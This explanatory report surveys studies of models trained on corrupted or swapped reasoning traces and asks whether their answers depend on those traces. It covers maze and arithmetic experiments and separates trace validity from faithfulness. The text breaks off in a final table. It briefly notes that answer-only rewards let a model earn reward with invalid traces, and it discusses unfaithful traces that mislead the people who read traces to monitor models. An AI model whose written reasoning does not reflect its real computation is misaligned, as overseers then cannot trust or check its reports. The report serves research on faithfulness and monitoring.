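# Whether models trained on corrupted reasoning traces give answers decoupled from those traces

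## Training a language model on corrupted reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. For a word problem, the trace might be five short lines of arithmetic, followed by a number as the answer. Many models score better on mathematics and planning problems when they write a trace first, and people commonly read the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer. Since 2025, several research groups have tested that interpretation by training models on examples with correct answers but traces that are wrong, scrambled or copied from another problem, and then examining what the models write on new problems.

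### How a model writes a trace and then an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or symbols. The network takes in all the text so far and returns a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of one-token steps, which Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, give in the standard form. With $x$ for the question, $z_1, \dots, z_T$ for the output tokens and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, it reads

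$$p_\theta(z \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

where $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

The model generates both the trace and the answer in this same loop. The boundary between them is a convention the model learns from its training data, usually a pair of special markers around each part. The program that scores the output checks only the answer.

A model generates its answer from both the question and the trace. It can copy the result from the last line of the trace, or work it out from the question without using what the trace states. A trace can also allow extra computation even if its words are irrelevant, because the network runs again for each trace token and later runs can use the intermediate values from earlier ones. A reader can't distinguish these cases from the finished text alone.

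### What supervised training rewards

The training method in most of this work is supervised: the researcher collects examples, each with a question $x_i$, a trace $r_i$ and an answer $y_i$, and adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the recorded trace and answer a higher probability. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, define the loss, the quantity to minimise, as a sum with one term for each example. The term for example $i$ is

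$$-\log p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x_i),$$

which is small when the model gives the recorded trace and answer a high probability. By the ordinary rules of probability the logarithm splits in two:

$$\log p_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x_i) = \log p_\theta(r_i \mid x_i) + \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, r_i).$$

The first part rewards the model for writing the recorded trace after the question. The second rewards it for writing the recorded answer after the question and that trace. Neither part contains any test of whether the trace is true, so training pushes the model towards a false trace just as it would towards a correct one. (During training the model always continues from the recorded tokens. On a new problem it has to continue from its own, so whatever it has learned to write as a trace is also what it then has in view when it answers.)

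If every $r_i$ is drawn at random from some other problem, it carries no information about $y_i$. A model that minimised the loss perfectly would then write a typical trace regardless of the question and get the answer from the question alone. Real training doesn't reach that minimum, and the network may still use the trace tokens for extra computation. So the formula gives some reason to expect answers that don't depend on the trace's content, but only an experiment can show whether a given model produces them.

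### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters, so it learns everything it can do from the researchers' dataset. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) took the design of a small open model, cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, set its parameters to random values and trained it on 500,000 mazes. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter network from scratch on about 51 million synthetic school mathematics problems, which a program generated during training.

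Fine-tuning takes a pretrained model, which has already learned from a very large body of text, and trains it further on a much smaller set of examples. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) fine-tuned chat models of roughly one to two billion parameters on 3,773 to 5,000 examples per dataset. In its study of mathematics, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 examples.

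Pretraining makes it harder to tell what a language model learned from corrupted traces. A fine-tuned model that writes nonsense and then answers correctly may already have been able to solve such problems, and may have learned only the expected format from fine-tuning. Valmeekam and colleagues raise this possibility about a pretrained model they fine-tuned on mazes, since its pretraining data may have included maze problems. Outsiders usually can't check, because developers seldom publish that data.

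It helps to compare the fine-tuned model's score with those of the pretrained model before any fine-tuning and a no-trace model, which is trained on the same questions and answers without the traces. Choosing a task that is rare in pretraining data also helps. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) used traces of small programs running on lists of integers partly for this reason. Training from scratch removes the influence of pretraining altogether, but the models are small and have learned a single task, so their behaviour is a weaker guide to that of large general models.

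### One problem, five traces

Each row of the table is a possible training example for this invented problem: *A shop has 3 shelves with 8 jars on each. Its cellar holds 5 crates. The shop sells 4 jars from the shelves. How many jars remain on the shelves?* The answer is 20.

| Version | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Shelves = 3. Jars per shelf = 8. Jars at first = 3 × 8 = 24. Jars sold = 4. Jars left = 24 − 4 = 20. | 20 |
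| Swapped from another problem | Buses = 2. Seats per bus = 30. Seats in all = 2 × 30 = 60. Seats taken = 45. Seats free = 60 − 45 = 15. | 20 |
| Wrong fact chosen | Crates = 5. Jars per shelf = 8. Jars at first = 5 × 8 = 40. Jars sold = 4. Jars left = 40 − 4 = 36. | 20 |
| Tokens shuffled (first two sentences) | = per 8 . Jars Shelves . = shelf 3 Jars at first = 3 × 8 = 24. Jars sold = 4. Jars left = 24 − 4 = 20. | 20 |
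| Digits randomised | Shelves = 7. Jars per shelf = 2. Jars at first = 5 × 9 = 61. Jars sold = 0. Jars left = 38 − 6 = 17. | 20 |

From here on, a "corrupted trace" means a trace that someone has deliberately made wrong, irrelevant or unreadable. The answer paired with the trace does not change, and it is correct unless the text says otherwise.

Valmeekam and colleagues made swapped traces by shuffling them among their mazes, so each maze kept its own correct path but got the search record of an unrelated maze. Puduppully and colleagues took their swapped traces from independently generated problems. They also made a second version in which the borrowed trace had as many operations as the correct one, which removes one mismatch between trace and problem. Bhambri and colleagues used questions about a passage of text. A correct trace in their data gives the type of question and quotes the fact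 that answers it, while a corrupted trace has the wrong type and a wrong fact.

The shuffled row follows the method of Puduppully and colleagues, who jumbled the tokens of the first part of the trace into one unreadable block and left the remaining sentences alone. Li and colleagues replaced digits with random ones from 0 to 9, and in separate experiments deleted, reordered or replaced whole steps. They specify that the solution after the trace stayed intact when they edited whole steps, but not when they randomised digits, so the digit case is less certain to fit the definition above.

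These corruptions remove different things. The swapped trace keeps the form of a solution but contains nothing about the jars. The randomised trace keeps the words and the order of operations but loses the original numbers. The wrong-fact trace still has some of the right problem's facts, the 8 and the 4. The shuffled trace keeps all the content but in a useless order, and its last sentence states the answer. A model that copied the last number of its trace would be right on the correct and shuffled rows and wrong on the other three. Pooling results from all of these corruptions would therefore be a mistake, because they don't measure the same thing.

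Errors also differ in how far they spread. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* distinguishes static noise, which is added to a finished trace and leaves later steps unchanged, from dynamic noise, which is introduced while the trace is being computed and changes the steps that follow. For example, if a trace contains the error 3 × 8 = 26, the noise is static if the next step is still 24 − 4 = 20 and dynamic if it becomes 26 − 4 = 22. In the dynamic case, the trace contradicts the answer it is paired with.

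The studies also vary the amount of corruption in different ways. Valmeekam and colleagues varied the share of training examples with a swapped trace and left the rest clean. Puduppully and colleagues varied the share of sentences shuffled within each trace. A model trained on "half corrupted" data therefore sees many complete, correct derivations in the first study but none in the second.

### Traces that end in a wrong answer

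Other work trains models on traces that lead to wrong answers. Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem from a model at least as capable as the one they meant to train, and built one of their training sets entirely from solutions with wrong final answers. For the jar problem, such a trace might be 3 × 8 = 24, then 24 − 4 = 21, answer 21. Most of the trace is correct but the answer is wrong, which is nearly the reverse of what the table above shows. Li and colleagues also include a condition of this type, in addition to their corrupted digits and steps.

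The two designs leave different explanations open. If a model improves after training on wrong answers, the sound steps could explain the improvement, and so could ability the model already had. It cannot have learned by matching questions to correct answers, because the data contained none. With corrupted traces, every example includes the correct answer, so the model may have learned from the answers and ignored the traces. The no-trace model is therefore an important comparison, because it shows how much a model can learn from the questions and answers alone.

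### Why researchers build such data

When training on correct traces raises a model's accuracy, the cause could be the information in the traces or the computation that the extra tokens allow. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) frames the question as how much of the benefit comes from each ("chain of thought" is another name for a trace). Corrupting the traces is a way to separate the two effects. A trace swapped in from another problem has the vocabulary, layout and approximate length of a real one, but it isn't relevant to the problem being solved. If accuracy collapses when a model trains on swapped traces, relevance mattered, whereas similar accuracy would mean the gain came from something else.

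Valmeekam and colleagues note that earlier work on trace training scored the final answers without checking the traces or trying deliberately irrelevant ones, so it did not establish what caused the gain. This matters in practice because, as Puduppully and colleagues note, developers and safety researchers read traces to debug systems and watch for misconduct. They also note that prominent recipes for reinforcement learning (training by reward) mainly reward the correct answer. A model can therefore earn the reward even when its trace is invalid.

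### Checking a trace by program

Showing that a model writes bad steps requires checking them, which is nearly impossible for the traces of large commercial models. These traces run to dozens of pages of ordinary language, as Valmeekam and colleagues observe, and a sentence can often be read in several ways. A second language model could judge the steps, but Bhambri and colleagues reject this for building training data because the judge also makes errors, and nobody could then tell whether the trained model was responding to the correctness of the traces or to the judge's biases.

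So researchers prefer tasks in which a program knows what a correct derivation looks like. In mazes the program replays the recorded search move by move. In the question-answering data it compares the stated question type and the quoted fact with the right ones. The checker of Puduppully and colleagues works on traces much like those in the table and applies four tests:

- each name in a step has a definition earlier in the trace;
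- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes for it;
- the arithmetic is right;
- the trace ends by defining the quantity in the question.

The second test catches most of the errors that a casual reader would miss. In the wrong-fact row, 5 × 8 = 40 is correct arithmetic, and only a comparison with the problem shows that the step should have used the number of shelves instead of the number of crates. The swapped row has no internal errors.

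A trace is valid if it passes a check of this kind. Researchers score answer accuracy separately, as the share of problems with a correct final answer, whatever the trace looks like. Because one slip makes a whole trace invalid, invalid traces range from those with a single misread quantity to derivations for another problem. The checks also miss some errors. The one above ignores which operation joins two quantities, so "Jars at first = 3 + 8 = 11" would pass. More importantly, the check only tests whether the text of the trace is correct, and can't show that the model used it.

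### The question in two parts

A model trained on corrupted traces very likely goes on writing invalid steps when it meets new problems, because the training loss rewards reproducing such steps. A checker can test this by counting them, but the count doesn't show whether the model's answers depend on those steps. A right answer after an invalid trace might be independent of the trace, or it might come from the few valid steps or from computation the network carried out while writing the invalid ones. "Depend" can also mean several things here, so an experiment that rules out dependence in one sense may not rule it out in another.

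## What it means for an answer to be decoupled from its trace

Researchers use "decoupled" to describe different findings. Puduppully and colleagues apply it to correct answers that come with invalid traces, while Bhambri and colleagues apply it to a weak correlation between trace accuracy and answer accuracy. Neither finding shows that a model ignored its trace, though readers could easily take "decoupled" to mean that. The table separates four senses of the word, each of which needs its own measurement.

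| Sense | Meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence | Some correct answers follow invalid traces. | Check the trace and the answer of each output, then count. |
| Statistical independence | Answers are correct equally often after valid and invalid traces. | Compare the rows of a two-by-two table of counts. |
| Causal independence | The answer stays the same when someone changes the trace and keeps the question. | Edit traces and have the model answer again. |
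| Dispensability | A no-trace model is just as accurate. | Train a second model without traces. |

### Counting valid traces and correct answers

A single output is enough to show that co-occurrence happens, so it is more useful to know how often it does. Puduppully and colleagues published the counts for a model they had trained only on correct traces. They tested it on 4,096 problems that needed 20 operations each, while the training problems needed at most 15.

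| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid trace | 3,154 | 132 |
| Invalid trace | 256 | 554 |

The 256 correct answers with invalid traces are the cases of co-occurrence. Whether that is a lot depends on the denominator: they make up 7.5% of the correct answers but 31.6% of the invalid traces. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, define a separate ratio for each denominator, and a reader comparing papers has to check which one a percentage uses. (The opposite corner is mostly a gap in the checker. In 124 of the 132 outputs with a valid trace and a wrong answer, the last step reads the right quantities but multiplies them in the wrong pairs.)

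Statistical independence requires

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{invalid}).$$

In this table, the left side is 96.0% and the right side is 31.6%. So this model shows co-occurrence, but the validity of its trace is still strong evidence about its answer.

The comparison needs cases in both rows. Valmeekam and colleagues and Puduppully and colleagues found no valid traces from their models trained on swapped traces, which leaves the top row empty. Trace validity is then constant, and a constant is statistically independent of everything. The claim of independence is therefore true for such a model, but we learn nothing from it about how the model reached its answers.

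Bhambri and colleagues had both kinds of trace to compare, and they used a chi-squared test to check whether trace accuracy and answer accuracy were independent in two models trained on wrong traces. The test statistic grows with the gap between the observed counts and the counts expected under independence. If the two are independent, it exceeds 3.841 only 5% of the time. They obtained 0.34 and 2.93 and concluded that trace accuracy and answer accuracy are independent.

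That conclusion is too strong, because a value below the threshold means only that the data don't rule out independence. Suppose a model answers correctly after 80% of its 20 valid traces and 60% of its 380 invalid ones. The test gives 3.19, which is below the threshold despite a gap of 20 percentage points. To support independence, a study would need to report the size of the gap and the range of gaps that fit its data.

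### Changing the trace or leaving it out

Counts can't establish causation, since a hard problem may lead to both a bad trace and a bad answer. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) diagrams the possible causal relationships. In a "causal chain", the instruction produces the trace, and the trace alone produces the answer. In a "common cause", the instruction produces both, with no causal link between them, so they are statistically independent for any given instruction. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) uses the same diagrams and describes the trace in the common-cause case as more like an explanation of a belief the model already has. In a third arrangement, "full connection", both the instruction and the trace affect the answer. This most closely matches how a language model generates text, though a model with this structure can still behave like either of the simpler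 two.

A researcher can test whether an answer causally depends on its trace by holding the question fixed, changing the trace and looking at the answer. Wang and colleagues define two extremes, "stepwise" reasoning, where the answer follows from the written step whatever the question was, and "skip-step" reasoning, where it follows from the question whatever the written step was. Most real cases will fall between them. The result also depends on the edit, since an answer may stay the same when the trace is paraphrased but change when a number in it is altered. Anyone claiming causal independence therefore has to state which changes the claim covers.

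Dispensability compares two models with different training, so it doesn't show what either model does with a trace. It also depends on the starting model. Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks from scratch and tested them on mazes like those in training. The networks found a correct path 83.3% of the time when trained on swapped traces, which were irrelevant to the maze, and 10.0% of the time when trained without traces. For a fine-tuned pretrained model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 98.0% and 99.7%, so the irrelevant traces made little difference.

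### Why one sense does not imply another

Three invented models, each tested on 100 problems, show how the first three senses come apart.

| How the model answers | Valid trace, correct answer | Valid trace, wrong answer | Invalid trace, correct answer | Invalid trace, wrong answer | Can editing the trace change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the last number in its trace | 80 | 0 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
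| Copies a name from the fact its trace quotes | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 | Yes |
| Works from the question and ignores the trace | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | No |

The number-copying model gives five correct answers after invalid traces because two errors happen to cancel, as in 3 × 8 = 25 followed by 25 − 4 = 20. Correct answers and invalid traces therefore co-occur. But the answers still depend on the traces statistically, since they are correct after 100% of valid traces and only 25% of invalid ones, and causally, since the model takes them from the trace.

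The name-copying model writes traces like those of Bhambri and colleagues, with a question type and a quoted fact. If it always quotes the right fact, gets the type wrong half the time and miscopies the name one time in ten, its answers are correct 90% of the time whether or not the trace is valid. Answer correctness is then exactly statistically independent of trace validity, but replacing the quoted fact with a different one still changes the answer.

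The model that ignores its trace gives answers that are causally independent of the trace by construction. It gets both the trace and the answer right on the 50 easy problems and both wrong on the 50 hard ones, so trace validity predicts answer correctness perfectly and no correct answer follows an invalid trace.

If trace validity and answer correctness are statistically independent, invalid traces and correct answers must sometimes co-occur, unless the model never writes an invalid trace or never answers correctly.

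Causal independence also doesn't mean that the trace can be removed without lowering accuracy. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) put meaningless filler, such as a row of dots or a count from one upwards, between a question and its answer. On a task about the positions of letters, both kinds raised the accuracy of DeepSeek, an open-weight model, from 61% to 70%. The dots contain no information about the question, so their content can't explain the gain. Filler before the question gave no gain, which fits the idea that the network uses the extra positions to work on a question it has already read.

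A model's answers can depend completely on its trace even when the trace does not improve accuracy. For example, a model might copy its answers from its trace on problems so easy that a no-trace model would score just as well.

### Validity and faithfulness

None of these measurements assesses faithfulness. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on to reach its answer. It calls a trace valid when its steps are correct under the rules of the problem and consistent with each other and with the conclusion. Unlike validity, faithfulness depends on how the text relates to the computation inside the network.

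The jar problem from earlier (3 shelves with 8 jars each, 4 jars sold, answer 20) shows how a trace's validity can differ from its faithfulness. Suppose a model misreads the 8 as a 6, computes with the 6 and writes 3 × 6 = 18, then 18 − 4 = 14, answer 14. The trace is invalid but faithful, because it accurately records what went wrong. Now suppose a model recalls the answer 20 from having seen the problem before, then writes out the textbook derivation, which it didn't use to get the answer. That trace is valid but unfaithful. The first trace is much more useful for debugging the system.

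Nwadike and colleagues suggest testing faithfulness by changing a step that ought to matter and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. This links faithfulness to causal dependence, but the two are not identical, since a network could use the tokens of a trace in a way unrelated to what they mean to a reader.

Papers in this field use "faithful" in different ways. Wang and colleagues give a "consistency-based" definition that counts any output with a wrong step as unfaithful, which would include the misread jar problem. They point out that this definition doesn't involve causal dependence and can't separate real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation added afterwards. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) likewise uses "faithful" to mean that the trace and the final answer agree. Both meanings are closer to what this report calls validity. Puduppully and colleagues keep the two terms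 separate and state that their experiments don't measure whether a trace is a faithful record.

### What swapped traces teach

Recall that a model with the lowest possible loss on swapped traces would write a typical trace whatever the question, and answer from the question alone. The two parts of the loss make this exact. Write $X$ for the question, $T$ for the trace paired with it in the training data and $A$ for the answer. Let $q$ stand for the probabilities in the data and $p$ for those of the model. Training maximises the average of

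$$\log p(T \mid X) + \log p(A \mid X, T).$$

Take the trace part first. For any one question $x$, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(T \mid x)] = -H\big(q(T \mid x)\big) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(T \mid x)\,\|\,p(T \mid x)\big).$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the traces for that question are and doesn't depend on the model. The divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between the data and the model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best model reproduces the data's trace probabilities, $p(T \mid X) = q(T \mid X)$. The same argument for the answer part gives $p(A \mid X, T) = q(A \mid X, T)$.

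With randomly swapped traces, $T$ comes from some other problem and is independent of $X$, so $q(T \mid X) = q(T)$. The question alone fixes the answer, so the trace adds nothing and $q(A \mid X, T) = q(A \mid X)$. The ideal predictor therefore has

$$p(T \mid X) = p(T), \qquad p(A \mid X, T) = p(A \mid X).$$

Bhambri and colleagues similarly suggest that when a model is trained on their wrong traces, the loss probably encourages it to reproduce the pairing of an incorrect trace with a correct answer.

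Two outputs that Puduppully and colleagues print from their swapped model look very much like this. One problem asks about the bones of a shark and the other about the animals in a "newt nook". For both, the model wrote the same three sentences about canned peas and canned broth, changing only the letters that stand for the quantities, and then gave the correct answers, 11 and 7. Their program always picked the most probable next token, so a model whose traces ignored the question would write the same trace every time. (Two examples are an illustration and not a measurement, of course.)

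Wang and colleagues note that a model trained on correct traces could compute the answer from the question, the written step or a mixture of both, and each would fit the data perfectly. Swapping the traces removes that ambiguity, because only the question still predicts the answer.

### Where real networks differ from the ideal

The derivation also predicts that swapped traces are unnecessary, since a model trained without traces would learn the same $p(A \mid X)$. This prediction fails for the mazes, where the small network gained more than 70 percentage points from traces unrelated to its problems. So the ideal predictor can't fully explain what that network learned.

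One possible reason is that the trace gives the network room for computation. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that a transformer, the standard language-model network, with a fixed number of layers can compute additional functions when given extra tokens that have no content. London and Kanade also found that two-layer transformers could learn parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones) with such tokens, but appeared unable to learn it without them. Another possibility is that learning to predict swapped traces may have helped the network represent mazes in general, since Valmeekam and colleagues observe that their swapped traces still have the right form and some generic information about mazes. The gap in accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

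Networks also don't always settle on the predictor with the lowest loss. Wang and colleagues trained small transformers on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, with arithmetic modulo 97. They put a random number in place of a number in some questions and of the computed number in some written steps, but left the answers unchanged. When 1% of questions and 10% of steps had errors, the question predicted the answer more reliably than the step did. The network first learned to answer from the step, then went through a mixed stage and ended up answering from the question. When the two rates were reversed, it kept using the step.

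When errors in the steps were rare enough, the networks kept using the step, even though computing the answer from the question would have lowered the loss slightly. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, because getting the answer takes one operation from the step and two from the question. They support this explanation with the finding that networks kept using the step at higher error rates when the question contained three operations.

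The same training data can also produce different kinds of dependence between answer and trace, depending on when training stops. In experiments on comparing and sorting with correct traces, *The Kinetics of Reasoning* found a middle period in which models got answers right before they followed the written procedure. This gap closed with further training.

Finally, the derivation applies only to data like the training data. A model trained on swapped traces has almost never seen a trace that fits its question. According to the formula, giving it a correct trace should not change its answer, but it has had so little training on such cases that it might behave differently.

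### Corruptions that leave information in the trace

The argument for swapped traces relies on $T$ being independent of $X$. Many corruptions break that condition, and even swapping can. When Puduppully and colleagues matched the borrowed trace to the problem's number of operations, the trace still contained information about the length of the correct solution. If a researcher swaps only a share $s$ of the traces, the ideal predictor writes the problem's own trace with probability about $1 - s$, and a model that copied its answer from the trace would be correct at about the same rate.

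A trace that is always wrong also carries information. One of the datasets that Bhambri and colleagues used sorts questions about overlapping events into four types: equal, overlap, during and mix. Suppose the four types are equally common and the wrong label in each corrupted trace comes at random from the other three. Someone who can't see the question has a 1/4 chance of guessing its type. If that person then sees the label "equal", "equal" is ruled out, and each remaining type has probability

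$$\frac{\tfrac14 \times \tfrac13}{\tfrac14} = \frac13.$$

The wrong label rules out one of the four types, which raises the chance of a correct blind guess from 1/4 to 1/3. If there were only two types, it would reveal the right one. A label picked at random from all four, including the right one, would leave the chance at 1/4.

To match such data, the model must also learn to give the correct type a probability of zero, so it has to identify the correct type in order to avoid it. Its traces would always be invalid but would still depend on the question, unlike the canned peas. The question and the passage already determine the answer, so the answer doesn't have to depend on the label, but a network that can't work everything out from them could answer better by using the label.

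If only the beginning of a trace is scrambled, the intact ending can still state the answer, as in the shuffled jar trace. Puduppully and colleagues show an output in which the intact sentences use the values 13 and 22 from the scrambled block. Both values are correct, and so is the final answer. In another output, the first readable sentence uses a 5 from the scrambled block where the problem calls for 19. The arithmetic after that is correct, but the wrong value leads to a wrong answer. The checker rejects both traces, but the second is what one would expect from a model that takes its answer from the trace.

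## Maze solvers trained on search traces from other mazes

Mazes are useful for studying swapped traces because a search through one maze doesn't reveal the way through another. Valmeekam and colleagues first posted their maze experiments in May 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. Some of their figures changed a lot between versions, which affects how far the comparisons can be trusted.

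### The mazes and the search log

Each problem is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, and each cell is either free or a wall. The model reads the start cell, the goal cell and a list of the walls. It has to write a path to the goal that moves up, down, left or right through free cells. The test mazes come from five generating programs:

- Wilson's algorithm and Kruskal's algorithm make mazes without loops, so only one route connects any two cells.
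- Randomised depth-first search (DFS) also makes mazes without loops, but with long corridors and few branches.
- The "Drunkard's walk" carves a cave out of solid wall by moving at random, which leaves open chambers and loops.
- The Searchformer-style program turns 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random and discards mazes that are unsolvable or too easy. Its name comes from an earlier project that trained networks on search logs.

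A path counts as correct if it is legal, even if it isn't the shortest. This makes little difference in a maze without loops, but in the caves and the Searchformer-style mazes several different paths may count as correct.

The traces are logs of A* search, a standard method for finding shortest paths. A* keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a closed list of cells it has explored. For each cell $n$ it computes

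$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n), \qquad h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|,$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of steps from the start and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the steps still to go, which ignores walls. In each round A* takes the open cell with the lowest $f$, moves it to the closed list and puts its free neighbours on the open list. It stops when it closes the goal.

The program writes one log entry each time it opens or closes a cell. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, used the same set-up and printed a small example with no walls between the start (18, 11) and the goal (15, 12). These are some of its entries:

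| Log entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| close 18 11 c0 c4 | Explore the start cell: 0 steps taken, 4 estimated to go. |
| create 17 11 c1 c3 | Open the neighbour one step nearer the goal. |
| create 19 11 c1 c5 | Open the neighbour on the other side. |
| close 17 11 c1 c3 | Explore (17, 11), whose total of 4 is the joint lowest. |
| close 15 12 c4 c0 | Explore the goal and stop. |

The log has 25 entries for a path of four moves. Searches through real mazes produce much longer logs, and the models can handle up to 32,000 tokens.

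### How the validator replays a log

The validator reads the model's log from the beginning and carries out each entry on its own open and closed lists. It rejects the log in any of these cases:

- an entry is malformed;
- a "create" entry opens a cell that isn't next to the one just closed;
- an entry explores a wall;
- a "close" entry names a cell that isn't on the open list, or one that is already closed;
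- the log ends without closing the goal;
- the path written after the log doesn't match the search.

The earlier version of the paper also lists another error, closing a cell while another open cell has a lower $f$, but the later breakdown has no category for it. As with the mathematics checker, one error makes the whole trace invalid.

### Accuracy with correct, swapped and no traces

Valmeekam and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba. The smaller vocabulary described earlier reduced it from about 500 million parameters to about 380 million. They trained separate copies from scratch on the same 500,000 mazes and correct paths, changing only the traces, and tested each copy on 1,000 new mazes of each type.

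The table gives accuracy on Wilson mazes for models trained on Wilson mazes. The lower rows come from the earlier version of the paper, which used fewer training steps.

| Training set | No traces | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 mazes, published version | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| 500,000 mazes, earlier version | 3.3% | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| 50,000 mazes, earlier version | 4.0% | 50.1% | 51.6% |

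Since no trace from the swapped models passed the validator, every one of their correct answers is a case of co-occurrence.

The swapped model's lead of 3.4 points in the top row is weak evidence that swapped traces are better than correct ones. With 1,000 test mazes per model, the difference has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of mazes alone, and variation between training runs adds to that. The lower rows suggest that the training run matters a lot. In the earlier version, ten times as much data made the correct-trace model worse, and the longer runs in the published version then raised its accuracy from 31.9% to 79.9%.

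The swapped model outscores the no-trace model by at least 47 points in every row, which is far too large a gap to explain this way, so the trace is necessary for this network. Puduppully and colleagues found no such gain in school mathematics, where their swapped model scored 81.7% and their no-trace model 87.6% on problems like those in training.

The large benefit seen in the mazes also did not appear in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, which Valmeekam and colleagues included in the earlier version. They trained models on 50,000 small puzzles and tested them on puzzles with longer solutions than the training average. The no-trace model solved 18.1%, the swapped model 2.3% and the correct-trace model 1.1%. Both kinds of trace lowered accuracy, which shows that long traces do not always help.

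### Training on Searchformer-style mazes

The advantage of swapped traces was clearest when Valmeekam and colleagues trained on 500,000 Searchformer-style mazes. They repeated some of the runs with different random starting parameters ("new weights" in the table) or a different random assignment of traces to mazes ("new shuffle").

| Test mazes | Correct | Correct, new weights | Swapped | Swapped, new weights | Swapped, new shuffle |
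|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 40.8% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 48.5% | 42.8% |
| Kruskal | 44.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% | 54.9% | 49.6% |
| DFS | 19.9% | 20.6% | 29.0% | 30.7% | 28.8% |
| Drunkard | 62.1% | 66.3% | 95.4% | 87.8% | 92.5% |
| Searchformer-style | 56.2% | 64.9% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 86.4% |

On Drunkard mazes, the first swapped model solved 95.4%, against 62.1% for the correct-trace model. On every maze type except Wilson, the worst of the three swapped runs beat the better of the two correct-trace runs. Repeating a run changed accuracy by up to 9 points, so two or three runs are too few to measure the variation well. However, the gaps of more than 20 points in the last two rows are hard to attribute to chance.

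The paper's abstract emphasises that models trained on corrupted traces generalise better out of distribution. But in this table their advantage is as large on Searchformer-style mazes, the type used in training, as on the Drunkard caves, so better generalisation can't fully explain it.

With less training data, the correct-trace model did better on some tests. In the earlier version, after training on 50,000 Searchformer-style mazes, the swapped model solved 23.4% of new mazes of that type and the correct-trace model solved 47.0%. On Wilson mazes, the scores were 6.8% and 28.5%. The swapped model still did better on Drunkard mazes, with 60.9% to 44.3%. Whether irrelevant traces lead to better results than relevant ones seems to depend on the amount of data and training as well as on the test.

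Swapped models may do better partly because they finish their traces more often. A model trained on correct traces has to search the maze in front of it, and on an unfamiliar maze the search can go wrong before the model writes a path. Palod and colleagues gave their correct-trace model 100 grids with no obstacles between start and goal. It solved only 5, and on some of the easiest it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. A swapped model can write a familiar kind of search whatever maze it sees. The errors fit this explanation. Of the traces from the correct-trace model trained on Searchformer-style mazes, 31.1% were unparseable, compared with 4.5% for its swapped counterpart. Neither paper tests the explanation directly, which could be done by comparing the two models only on mazes where both finish their traces.

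### What the invalid traces contain

An invalid trace could be a slightly faulty search of the right maze, so Valmeekam and colleagues recorded the first error in each trace. They left out later errors because one bad entry often causes many more. The figures cover the models' answers on the test sets.

| First error | Swapped, trained on Wilson | Swapped, trained on Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|
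| Closes a cell that is not on the open list | 59.4% | 61.4% |
| Explores a wall | 30.5% | 34.1% |
| Cannot be parsed | 10.1% | 4.5% |

A search of another maze would produce this pattern because it begins by closing that maze's start cell. In the current maze, that cell is usually a wall or a free cell that the search hasn't opened, and each case gives one of the two main errors. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the swapped models systematically write traces for a different maze.

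The breakdown supports the claim that the traces are not searches of the current maze. It is weaker evidence that each trace is a coherent search of some other maze, because the validator may classify a trace by its first entry alone, in which case it would count a trace that continued with nonsense in the same way. A stricter test would treat the trace's start cell as the true start and check whether the remaining entries are consistent with one another. Comparing traces across test mazes would also show whether they vary with the question at all. The ideal predictor from the previous section would draw its search from the same distribution for every maze, so this comparison would show how close the real network comes to that ideal.

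Despite that gap, the breakdown shows that the swapped models' correct answers must come from the maze description, with whatever help the network gets from the additional tokens. A model can't find the route through a maze by copying a path from a search that starts somewhere else. A swapped trace is therefore much more informative than a trace made invalid by a single error, which could still contain the whole route.

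### Partly swapped training sets

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on sets of 50,000 Wilson mazes in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the examples had swapped traces and the rest kept their own. Before any reinforcement learning, which this report covers later, the models scored as follows:

| Share swapped | Accuracy, Wilson | Accuracy, Kruskal | Accuracy, DFS | Correct answers with valid traces, Wilson |
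|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 64.7% | 67.9% | 44.5% | 84.9% |
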